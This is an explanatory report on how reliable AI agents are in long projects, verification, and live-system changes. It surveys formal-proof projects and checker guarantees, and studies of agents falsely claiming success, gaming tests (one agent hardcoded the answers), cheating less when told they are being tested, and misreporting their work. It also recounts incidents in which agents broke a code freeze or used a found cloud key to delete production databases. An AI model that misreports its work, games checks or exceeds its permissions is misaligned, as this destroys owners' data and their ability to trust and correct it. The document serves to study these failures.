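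The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved them to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, says the platform organizes a project as a single tree of statements linked by proofs.

Each unit of work in Prove2Me is one statement. An agent can prove it directly, or split it by writing several smaller statements and proving that together they imply the larger one. Lean can check the proof of that implication before anyone has proved the smaller statements. The platform records the links, so any agent can look up which open statements are ready to work on. When an agent proves the last open statement below a theorem, the platform marks the theorem as proved too. An agent therefore needs only one statement, the statements below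 it and a way to search what others have finished, and doesn't have to remember the project.

This isolation led to duplication. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes an assessment, written by Claude after the run, which found that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The proof is still correct, but it is much longer and harder to maintain than it had to be.

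Splitting a statement can also produce smaller statements that are false. Other agents usually checked each new statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and by 12:54 p.m. had proved the whole branch that depended on it.

People contributed less than in most large projects, but the agents built on earlier human work. The proof follows a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's argument, uses Lean's mathematical library and adapts 106 files from two earlier human-led projects. During the run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the goal. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by telling the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

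### Estimates of their own time

The record of the Fermat run also contains some of the agents' estimates of how long their work would take:

- On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan put the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem at one to three weeks. The agents finished it at about 9:40 that evening.
- One agent had labelled a lemma as taking "days". Another noticed that it depended on a result by the mathematician Kenneth Ribet, which the project had rated at months. The agents finished the part of Ribet's result that they needed a week later.
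- On the tenth day, an agent took over a step estimated at "weeks" and completed it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained that a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained most of the hard part.

Claude chose most of the published excerpts for their memorable moments, so they can't show how accurate its estimates are on average, but they do show two sources of error. Claude overlooked a dependency when it estimated "days" and work that was already done when it estimated "weeks". Both errors would carry over into a schedule that puts the longest jobs first, but not into one that follows Graham's simple rule, which doesn't use estimates.

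### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment that replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools. A thousand agents, one leading and 999 helping, each worked in an isolated virtual machine and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They produced a proof of the same theorem in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens and a seventh as many lines of code.

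When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own machine solved this problem.

The experiment used more than ten times as many agents as the original run and was about nine times as fast. This is weak evidence for the value of extra agents, because the model was also newer and the starting point was better. The agents received 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones toward it. They also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. No researcher steered them after that, but the harness automatically sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to keep going.

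Those reminders address a known weakness. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when the model ends its turn before finishing the work, and for when coding agents repeat existing code instead of merging it.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project. In 24 days, dozens of agents turned the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into 43.1 million lines of Lean. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

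People did more of the planning in this project than in the Fermat runs. Engineers and mathematicians at the company directed the agents throughout. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start and list 31 human contributors. The project had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

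| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Supplied at the start | Goal statement, task platform, published proof, earlier Lean files | 60 statements, definitions, short sketch, 47 proved lemmas, team roles | Blueprint, published proofs |
| Human part during the run | Occasional priorities and encouragement | No steering by a researcher | Direction by engineers and mathematicians |

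All three projects had advantages that agents lack when they run a vending machine or a live server. Mathematicians had already worked out how to reach the goal, lemmas remained valid once proved, and Lean could reject a faulty proof as soon as an agent submitted it. The agents could therefore make many bad choices without undoing earlier progress.

The published proof of the classification was not entirely sound, however. Besides many small errors, Axiom found 34 noteworthy points where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. The most serious was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which relied on a claim that is false in at least one case, so following the original plan more carefully would not have helped. The 虎嗅网 article reports that the project repaired the gap with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon by proving a new theorem based on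 work Solomon published in 1976.

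## Checking whether the work is correct

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could rely on Lean to reject faulty proofs, but most jobs have no checker that good. Sikka and Sikka write that "verification of a task is often harder than the task itself" and conclude that, in general, one agent cannot check another's answer to a problem that takes n³ steps or more. This assumes that checking an answer takes at least as many steps as finding it, which is false for matrix multiplication but closer to the truth for the travelling salesman problem, both of which they use as examples of hard tasks.

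### Checking a matrix product

Suppose an agent claims that a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method would take n³ multiplications. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the claim without multiplying A by B:

1. Pick a random list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
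3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final lists differ, C is wrong. If they match, repeat with a new random list.

Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. A correct C always passes, but a wrong one passes a round with probability at most one half. This is because when C has a wrong entry in column j, switching the j-th number in r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two final lists, so the lists can match for at most one of the two choices.

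For example, the product of the matrices with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), (7, 8) has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the agent returns 51 instead of 50, checking with the list (1, 1) reveals the error, because step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94). Checking with the list (1, 0) does not, because both steps give (19, 43).

After 20 rounds, a wrong matrix has less than one chance in a million of passing. For n = 10,000, those rounds take 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. An agent can write the check in a few lines of code, but it must draw the random lists after C is final. Otherwise, a program with access to them beforehand could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

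Many other problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, checking a proposed set of package versions only requires looking for conflicts between them.

### Proving that a route is shortest

In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman must visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. Measuring a proposed route takes only n additions. Proving that no other route is shorter is harder, and this is what Sikka and Sikka mean by verification here. They count (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or roughly 10¹⁷ for 20 cities, and assume that a checker must compare the proposed route with all of them.

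An exact check needs far fewer steps. The Held–Karp algorithm, from 1962, uses the fact that the best way to finish a route depends only on which cities the salesman has visited and where he is now, not on the order of the earlier visits. For each set of cities and each possible last city, the algorithm keeps only the shortest path. It builds up from small sets to the full set, taking about n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities, that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. The checker then compares the shortest length with the proposed route's length, so anyone who can solve the problem can also check an answer with hardly any more work.

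The number of steps still grows exponentially. Sixty cities would take about 4 × 10²¹ steps, or more than 100,000 years at a billion steps per second. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and a method that ran in polynomial time would prove that P = NP. Real cases are often easier than the worst ones, and specialized programs have proved that a route through 85,900 points is the shortest possible. A delivery company rarely needs such a proof, because a short enough route will do.

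Sikka and Sikka are therefore right that some answers take too long to check. That limit depends on the question and applies equally to people and ordinary software.

### What different checkers guarantee

An agent usually has to choose among checkers that guarantee different things. The table lists them from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Checker | What a pass means | What it can miss |
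|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated theorem is true in every case it covers | A theorem that doesn't express what the user wanted |
| Type system | Certain kinds of error cannot occur on any input | Wrong results of the right kind |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | All other inputs, and requirements nobody tested |
| Second model | A model that didn't do the work found no fault | Anything that model overlooks or cannot see |
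| The agent's own review | The agent found no fault | Misunderstandings that affected both the work and the review |

With a proof checker such as Lean, a person has to read only the theorem and its definitions, not the proof. For software, the theorem describes what the program should do, and it is easy to leave something out. For example, if the theorem for a sorting program requires only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem must also require that the output contains the same items as the input.

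A persuasive argument cannot replace this kind of check. In *System card*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Taucher (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of a run by an older model, Claude Opus 4. The model concluded in its reasoning that a theorem could not be true, then returned a plausible-looking proof of it without mentioning the problem. If the theorem was false, a proof checker would have rejected the proof.

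A type system checks a program's text for operations on the wrong kind of value, such as adding a date to a customer's name. The check covers every input but catches only this kind of error, so it will accept a program that charges customers the wrong price as long as the price is a number. Because of Rice's theorem, it must also reject some programs that would have run without such an error.

Tests can check whether a program does what it is meant to do, but only on the inputs someone chose. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Passing a smaller set of tests does not by itself prove that the function is correct, because a program could store the expected answers to those tests and return wrong answers for all other inputs.

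Tests can still give good statistical evidence. If a program passes 300 tests chosen at random from real use, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a program with a 1% error rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time. As with Freivalds' method, this works only if the agent didn't know the tests when it wrote the program.

### False reports of success

When an agent finishes, its owner usually sees a short report, not the full record of the run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed success at the end, for example by reporting a refund that was not in the database. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not do the job or handed it over. The remaining 361 were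 unclear.

It is more useful for an owner to know how often a claim of success is false. Even if all 8,146 successful runs ended with such a claim, about 7% of the claims would be false. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

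False claims made up almost half of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% (15 of 442) in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

Coding agents' work reports often contain smaller errors too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) sampled from real sessions. A claim counted as unfaithful if it was false or went beyond what the records supported, so this does not mean 37% of the jobs failed.

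The same paper classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and tests that passed. One agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a 19-millisecond test against an imitation of the program that would load it, and told the user that it should start normally. The real program hung on the user's next try. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the service, though healthy, was still running the old version.

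Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final version of its program that it had never run.

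Newer models may make fewer false claims about their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 cases in 20,574 real coding sessions in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Of these cases, 22.6% involved inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work, and that share grew over time. But the overall rate of objections fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports didn't necessarily become more common.

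A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, covering matters such as failed attempts and remaining risks. They compared how many a reader could answer from different sources:

| Who answered, and from what | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model that read only the agent's reports | 52.0% |
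| A model that read everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| A model that read the full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

In one task, an agent found that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices with some custom user accounts. Its progress reports did not make this clear. The agent could usually answer when asked, but its owner would have had to know what to ask. This gap between what the agent reported and what it could answer also remained in the 30 tasks where the final fix passed hidden tests.

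### Whether models can review the work

An independent reviewer with the full record of a run can know almost as much about it as the agent that did the work, but may still misjudge it. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell false claims of success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the exact task specification. The models tended to trust confident language. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's final message.

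A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83. If people could inspect only 10% of runs, using the classifier to pick them would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge model. But half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and used on retail ones, or the reverse.

More recent models can do much better when they compare individual claims with the record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* tested GPT-6 Astra on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a procedure that listed the claims and looked for evidence for each one, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These results are not directly comparable with Advani's,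 where the judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, but they suggest that both the model and the instructions matter a great deal.

Evidence on self-review is weaker. Only 1,504 of the cases that Tang and colleagues collected had a visible resolution. In 3.0% of these, the agent corrected itself; in 91.5%, it corrected the problem after the developer objected; and in the rest, the developer took over. The 3.0% understates how often agents catch their own errors, because the researchers counted only problems that a developer had objected to and so missed any that agents fixed before anyone noticed.

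The self-correction rate was higher, at 20%, among resolved cases that involved malformed commands or wrong paths, where the shell often returns an error message at once. Self-review seems to work better when something outside the model shows that the work is wrong.

Without such a signal, an agent has to rely on its own confidence. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. An owner who sees only the answer can't tell when the confidence is justified.

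### Satisfying the test instead of the request

An agent that can see the tests may aim to pass them rather than follow the full instructions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each covering one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features in ways the written instructions required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

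Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger for weaker models and bigger programs. Among tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Among those over 25,000 lines, it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

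Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. This label is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't make its parts work together produces the same gap. Some cases were clearly deliberate, however. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognized the test programs and returned stored answers.

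Impossible tasks make it easier to tell gaming from honest mistakes, because an agent can pass them only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when told not to game the tests. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates do not estimate gaming in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible, but they show that an explicit instruction reduces gaming without eliminating it.

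Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one task, adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

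In some runs of the same experiment, Fable 5.2 both gamed the test and misreported what it had done. It described its solution using numbers that differed from those in its code, which made the solution look legitimate. When peralice first skimmed these runs, the explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault. The post describes all its findings as very tentative. Still, a low rate of cheating on a test may not carry over to ordinary use if the model can recognize the test.

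### Why a good checker makes an agent more reliable

An agent that usually fails can still deliver reliable work if it keeps trying until a result passes a perfect checker. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong results, the agent may stop at one of them. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct result but accepts a wrong one with probability b. The chance that the first accepted result is correct is p / (p + (1 − p)·b).

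| Share of wrong results the checker accepts | Correct if 30% of attempts succeed | Correct if 1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 20% | 68% | 5% |
| 100% (no checking) | 30% | 1% |

A checker needs to be more accurate for hard tasks than for easy ones. One that accepts only 1% of wrong results is excellent for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, but if the agent succeeds 1% of the time, about half of the results it delivers will be wrong. Extra attempts don't fix this, because they also give the checker more chances to accept a wrong result.

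Checking each result must also take little time and effort, because if an agent succeeds 1% of the time, even a perfect checker must examine 100 results on average to find a correct one. Lean can check that many automatically, but a human expert usually can't. Real attempts are also not fully independent. If an agent can see why the checker rejected its last result, it may fix the fault or find a way around the check, and finding ways around the check raises b over time.

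Checkers also affect training. Developers can automatically reward a model when its code passes tests or its proofs pass a proof checker, but they have no equally simple way to score a report's honesty. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why a growing share of developers' objections concern inaccurate reports, while a shrinking share concern the code itself.

Some results of the web server repair can be verified easily and accurately. The harness can fetch the home page, measure the free disk space and check whether the application is running, without relying on the agent's report. Checking that the disk won't fill again requires waiting for weeks or inspecting the cleanup settings. No command can show that nobody needed the old logs, and the agent will already have deleted them when someone asks for them.

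## Changing a running computer system

If an agent breaks a program it is writing, it can usually go back to an earlier version of the file. Mistakes on a running computer system are harder to undo, because customers use the system while the agent works, and its disk may hold the only copy of an order or a log. Computer scientists have proved three limits on what anyone can work out beforehand about changes to such systems, and have made a good case for a fourth. The limits concern permissions, package versions, the order of changes, and machines that stop responding. They apply to human administrators as well as to agents.

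### Whether a user can ever gain a permission

Suppose the owner of a web server wants to be sure that an agent can never delete the customer database. Checking the agent's current permissions is not enough, because other users can later pass theirs on to it.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes users and files. For example, Sam creates a file, becomes its owner, and then gives Joe the right to read it.

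No program can determine, for every permission table and every set of commands, whether some sequence of those commands could put a given right in a table cell that lacked it. The proof uses a permission system that imitates a Turing machine. Users stand for the cells of the machine's tape, with each user owning the next, rights stand for the symbols and the machine's states, and the commands carry out the machine's rules. One particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always predict whether a right can appear would therefore solve the halting problem.

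The simulated tape grows by creating new users, so the proof needs an unlimited supply of them. Every real system has a limit, so the question is decidable there, though it may still be hard. Harrison and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete even if nobody can create anything.

Simpler permission systems avoid the difficulty. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which a program can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues also found a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admit that such systems are unrealistic. Even creating a file takes two changes, one to add the file and one to record its owner. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected an error in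 the analysis of how hard this case is.)

In practice, administrators keep the rules simple and let only a few people grant rights, but they still have to look for indirect ways to gain a right. Suppose an agent may read a project folder, a file in that folder contains a cloud password, and anyone with the password can delete the database. The agent has no permission to delete the database but can gain it in two steps. If nobody ever loses a right and the lists of users and files are fixed, a program can find all such routes quickly, for the same reason that planning is easy when no action undoes another.

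An agent can search thousands of files for forgotten passwords much faster than a person, which makes it a good auditor. It is also more likely than a person to come across one while doing something else. A human administrator who finds a password will often stop to ask whose it is, but an agent may not have learned to do the same.

### Choosing compatible package versions

Suppose program A needs packages B and C, but B works only with version 1 of package D, and C only with version 2. If the computer can hold just one version of D, nobody can install A. With thousands of packages, finding a compatible set may require undoing earlier choices many times.

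research!rsc's *Version SAT* (2016), a post on a programming blog, proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. The proof turns a type of logic puzzle that is known to be NP-complete into an installation:

1. Each yes-or-no unknown in the puzzle becomes a package with versions 0 ("no") and 1 ("yes"), which cannot both be installed.
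2. Each condition becomes a package with three versions. For the condition "x is yes, or y is no, or z is yes", the first version needs x version 1, the second needs y version 0, and the third needs z version 1.
3. One more package needs the packages for all the conditions.

Finding a way to install the last package solves the puzzle, so a method that could quickly work out any installation could also quickly solve any such puzzle.

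Package managers, which install packages along with whatever those packages need, mostly rely on good search software to find a compatible set. *Dependency Solving Is Still Hard, but We Are Getting Better at It* (Abate, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2020) compared 18 package managers. It rated 12 as complete, meaning they always find a compatible set if there is one. Three were not complete, so they can wrongly report that an installation is impossible, and it was unclear whether the other three were complete.

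Several package managers use SAT solvers, programs that solve logic puzzles like the one in the proof. *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard* notes that these solvers are quick on many industrial problems. The programming language Julia adopted one in 2025. According to JuliaCon's *Pkg's new SAT-based version resolver* (2025), the new solver is faster than the approximate method it replaced and guarantees the best solution.

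Another approach is to change the rules so that the hard problem doesn't arise. In Go, a package can specify only the lowest version it accepts of each package it depends on. If B needs at least version 1.5 of D and C needs at least 1.6, version 1.6 satisfies both. *Package Managers à la Carte* (Gibb, Ferris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than thirty package managers, notes that Go's method takes time proportional to the size of the problem. But a Go package cannot declare that it fails with some newer version. Rust's package manager, Cargo, can instead install two major versions of the same package side by side. Containers avoid conflicts between applications by giving each application its own set of packages.

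An agent normally uses the same package manager as a person, so the theorem affects both equally. The harder part often comes after the solver finishes. As research!rsc points out, packages may have no declared conflict only because nobody has tested them together. An agent can keep installing and testing combinations, which is an advantage if it works on a copy of the server, since each attempt on the live one may break something.

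### The order of changes

Suppose one script replaces a settings file with the standard version, and another adds a line to the file. Both scripts succeed in either order, but the file ends up with the extra line only if the replacement runs first.

*Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) argues that such effects are common on real machines. It cites an analysis showing that the order in which packages are installed on Red Hat Linux can matter even when they declare no dependency on one another. An update can also alter the tool that makes the next update, and the paper compares a machine that updates itself to a Turing machine that rewrites its own program. It concludes that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is to make the same changes to both in the same order.

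Their argument is partly an analogy, and they hedge it with phrases such as "it appears", but Rice's theorem supports a precise version. Suppose script A runs a long calculation and then records the value of a setting, while script B changes that setting. If the calculation finishes, the two orders produce different final results. If it never finishes, neither order produces a final result. Therefore, no program can decide, for every pair of scripts, whether their order affects the final result. For two particular scripts that do finish, an administrator can try both orders on copies of the machine.

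Traugott and Brown recommend starting every machine from a known disk image and keeping a journal of all later changes. If a machine breaks, its administrators load the image, replay the journal and restore only the users' data from backup. A well-run organization should be able to rebuild its oldest and most complex machine this way, unattended, in about an hour. In 2002, Traugott and Brown estimated that more than 95% of organizations still made untested changes directly on live machines.

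When rebuilding a system, uninstalling a package doesn't necessarily restore the previous state, because the package may have overwritten older files. A replay can also fail if the package server now supplies newer versions, so the journal has to record exact version numbers. Some newer systems do much of this automatically. Kauhaus's *Thoughts on systems management methods* explains a company's move to NixOS, a version of Linux that builds the operating system from a written description. Order can still matter with such descriptions, as Quorum Systems (2026) found when automating the setup of live network equipment.

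The harness can record every command an agent runs, in order, while people who repair a server by hand seldom keep such a complete record. But the agent's record also includes failed attempts and commands that made sense only at that moment, so replaying it may not rebuild the machine. An agent that improvises on a live server can also make hundreds of undocumented changes in an afternoon. It is safer for the agent to edit the instructions for building the server, test them on a fresh machine, and then replace the live one.

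### A crashed machine or a slow one

If an online shop's main database server crashes, its standby server should take over. But if the main server is only slow and the standby takes over anyway, both may accept orders and end up with conflicting records. When a network can delay messages for any length of time, a lack of response isn't enough to tell whether the main server has crashed or is only slow.

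Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that this uncertainty can prevent machines from ever reaching agreement. In their model, several machines have to agree on one yes-or-no decision, such as whether to save or cancel a transaction. Every message eventually arrives but may take any amount of time. The machines have no synchronized clocks and make no random choices, and at most one may crash. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the machines reach a decision.

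The proof first shows that the outcome must be open in at least one starting situation. Otherwise, two starting situations that differ only in one machine's vote would lead to opposite decisions. If that machine crashed at once, the others couldn't tell the two situations apart and would have to make the same decision in both, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that from any open situation, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message at a moment that leaves the outcome open. Repeating this forever delivers every message but never produces a decision.

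The theorem still allows a procedure that never produces two conflicting decisions, as long as it may sometimes wait forever. Fischer and colleagues also stress that the problem can be solved in practice under more realistic timing assumptions, or if it is enough to reach a decision with probability 1.

Administrators usually set a timeout, such as 30 seconds, after which the software assumes that an unresponsive main server has failed. Because this assumption can be wrong, careful designs also require a majority of servers to approve the takeover, or cut off the old server before the standby starts.

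When a command times out, an agent can't tell whether it was carried out. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund $50 and gets no reply. If the request failed, the agent should send it again, but if only the confirmation is late, a second request will pay the customer twice. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number so that the service can ignore duplicates. A person can also phone the data center and ask someone to look at the machine. An agent can keep checking all night, but often only through the same unreliable network.

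### What makes an action recoverable

Since nobody can foresee every effect of a change, administrators try to make sure they can recover from it. An action is recoverable if someone can return the system to an acceptable state soon enough, using things that the action did not damage. Recoverability depends more on preparation than on the command.

| Precaution | Example on the web server | What can still go wrong |
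|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Listing the files that a command would delete | The files may change before the real run |
| Snapshot | Copying the state of the disk before the change | Restoring it loses any orders placed since |
| Repeatable command | "Make sure automatic log cleanup is on", which has the same effect if it runs twice | The command may be wrong the first time |
| Staged rollout | Changing one server out of twenty and watching it for a day | All twenty may share one database |
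| Narrow credentials | A password that allows deletion only in the log folder | The agent may delete the wrong logs |

These precautions make up for one another's limitations. A dry run shows which logs an agent would delete but not whether an auditor needs them. In the web-server repair, the agent could have copied the old logs to cheap storage before deleting them from the full disk, so the owner would still have them if someone asked for them a month later.

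Restoring a snapshot can't undo an action that affects things outside the system, such as emailing a customer. At best, someone can send a correction. Such actions need approval beforehand more than others do.

A mistake in a network change can also cut off the connection that the administrator needs to fix it. Quorum Systems advises arranging a way to recover, including a separate connection to the hardware, before the first automated run. Another common technique is to have the machine undo the change after five minutes unless someone confirms that it still works. This suits agents well because an agent that has locked itself out can't physically access the machine to fix it.

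Permission rules can also be tested with a dry run. McCann's design requires every program to propose its actions for approval, and it records all the proposals. An administrator can replay last week's proposals against a new rule to see which ones it would have blocked, without carrying out any of them. The replay is accurate only if the record also contains everything else the rule depends on, such as an account's balance at the time.

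### Agents that damaged live systems

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells security software for AI, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Without the number of jobs agents did safely, the count can't show how often they cause damage. But individual cases show which decisions went wrong and which precautions were missing.

The best documented incident is the Replit deletion of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from a user's descriptions. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent ran unauthorized commands and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database.

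When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted breaking his instructions and blamed panic after database queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent's explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behavior without a reliable record of what led to it.

The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion could not be rolled back, but Lemkin wrote in posts reprinted by LatestLY that the rollback worked. In a description quoted by The Stack, Replit promises that the feature will undo "any database changes" but mentions only the development environment, where software is built and tested. That left some doubt about whether the feature also covered production, the live system that customers use. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such claims.

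Lemkin complained that the agent ignored orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, focused more on what the agent could access. He said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he also said the company had backups. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Both changes can protect live data even if an agent disregards its instructions.

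In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model, deleted the production database and backups of a startup called PocketOS during a routine task. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in the company's code and used it to reach the database. Smith and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, both report that the deletion took nine seconds. The key gave the agent far more power than a routine task requires, including the power to delete the backups.

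Another agent destroyed a database in July 2026 because it mistook production for a test environment. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, had unrestricted rights and that backups saved only part of the data. Unlike Replit's agent, it did not mislead the user about the damage. It wrote, in translation, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." An honest report lets the owner start recovery at once, though data with no backup may still be lost.

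In the fourth case, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's own files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to other folders. A delete command that follows a junction also empties the folder it links to. A dry run that followed links in the same way would have listed the files in that folder.

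When an agent can delete more than 450 files per second, or a whole database in nine seconds, a person watching the screen has no time to step in. Supervision works only if the harness holds a destructive command until someone approves it and the approval request clearly shows what the command will delete.

### Bad judgment and theorems

Avoiding these four failures did not require solving a hard problem. Replit's agent only had to follow a plain instruction not to make changes. The agent that confused two databases could have checked which one it was connected to before changing it, and a command can show whether a Windows folder is a junction.

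The PocketOS deletion comes closest to one of the theorems, because it depended on whether an agent could gain a permission that nobody meant to give it. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, but it was easy to answer here because the agent only needed to read a file and use the key inside it. Tools that search code for stored keys are widely available, and a key with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had found it.

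The failures that the theorems do predict look different:

- A review of permissions misses a long and unusual chain of grants.
- An installer runs out of time although a compatible set of packages exists.
- Two servers receive the same updates in a different order, and one of them later fails.
- A standby takes over from a server that was only slow, and both accept orders.

Even a careful person or a well-written script can run into these failures, and a more capable model cannot eliminate them entirely. They are also less newsworthy than an agent wiping a database, so the lack of news coverage doesn't show that they are rare.

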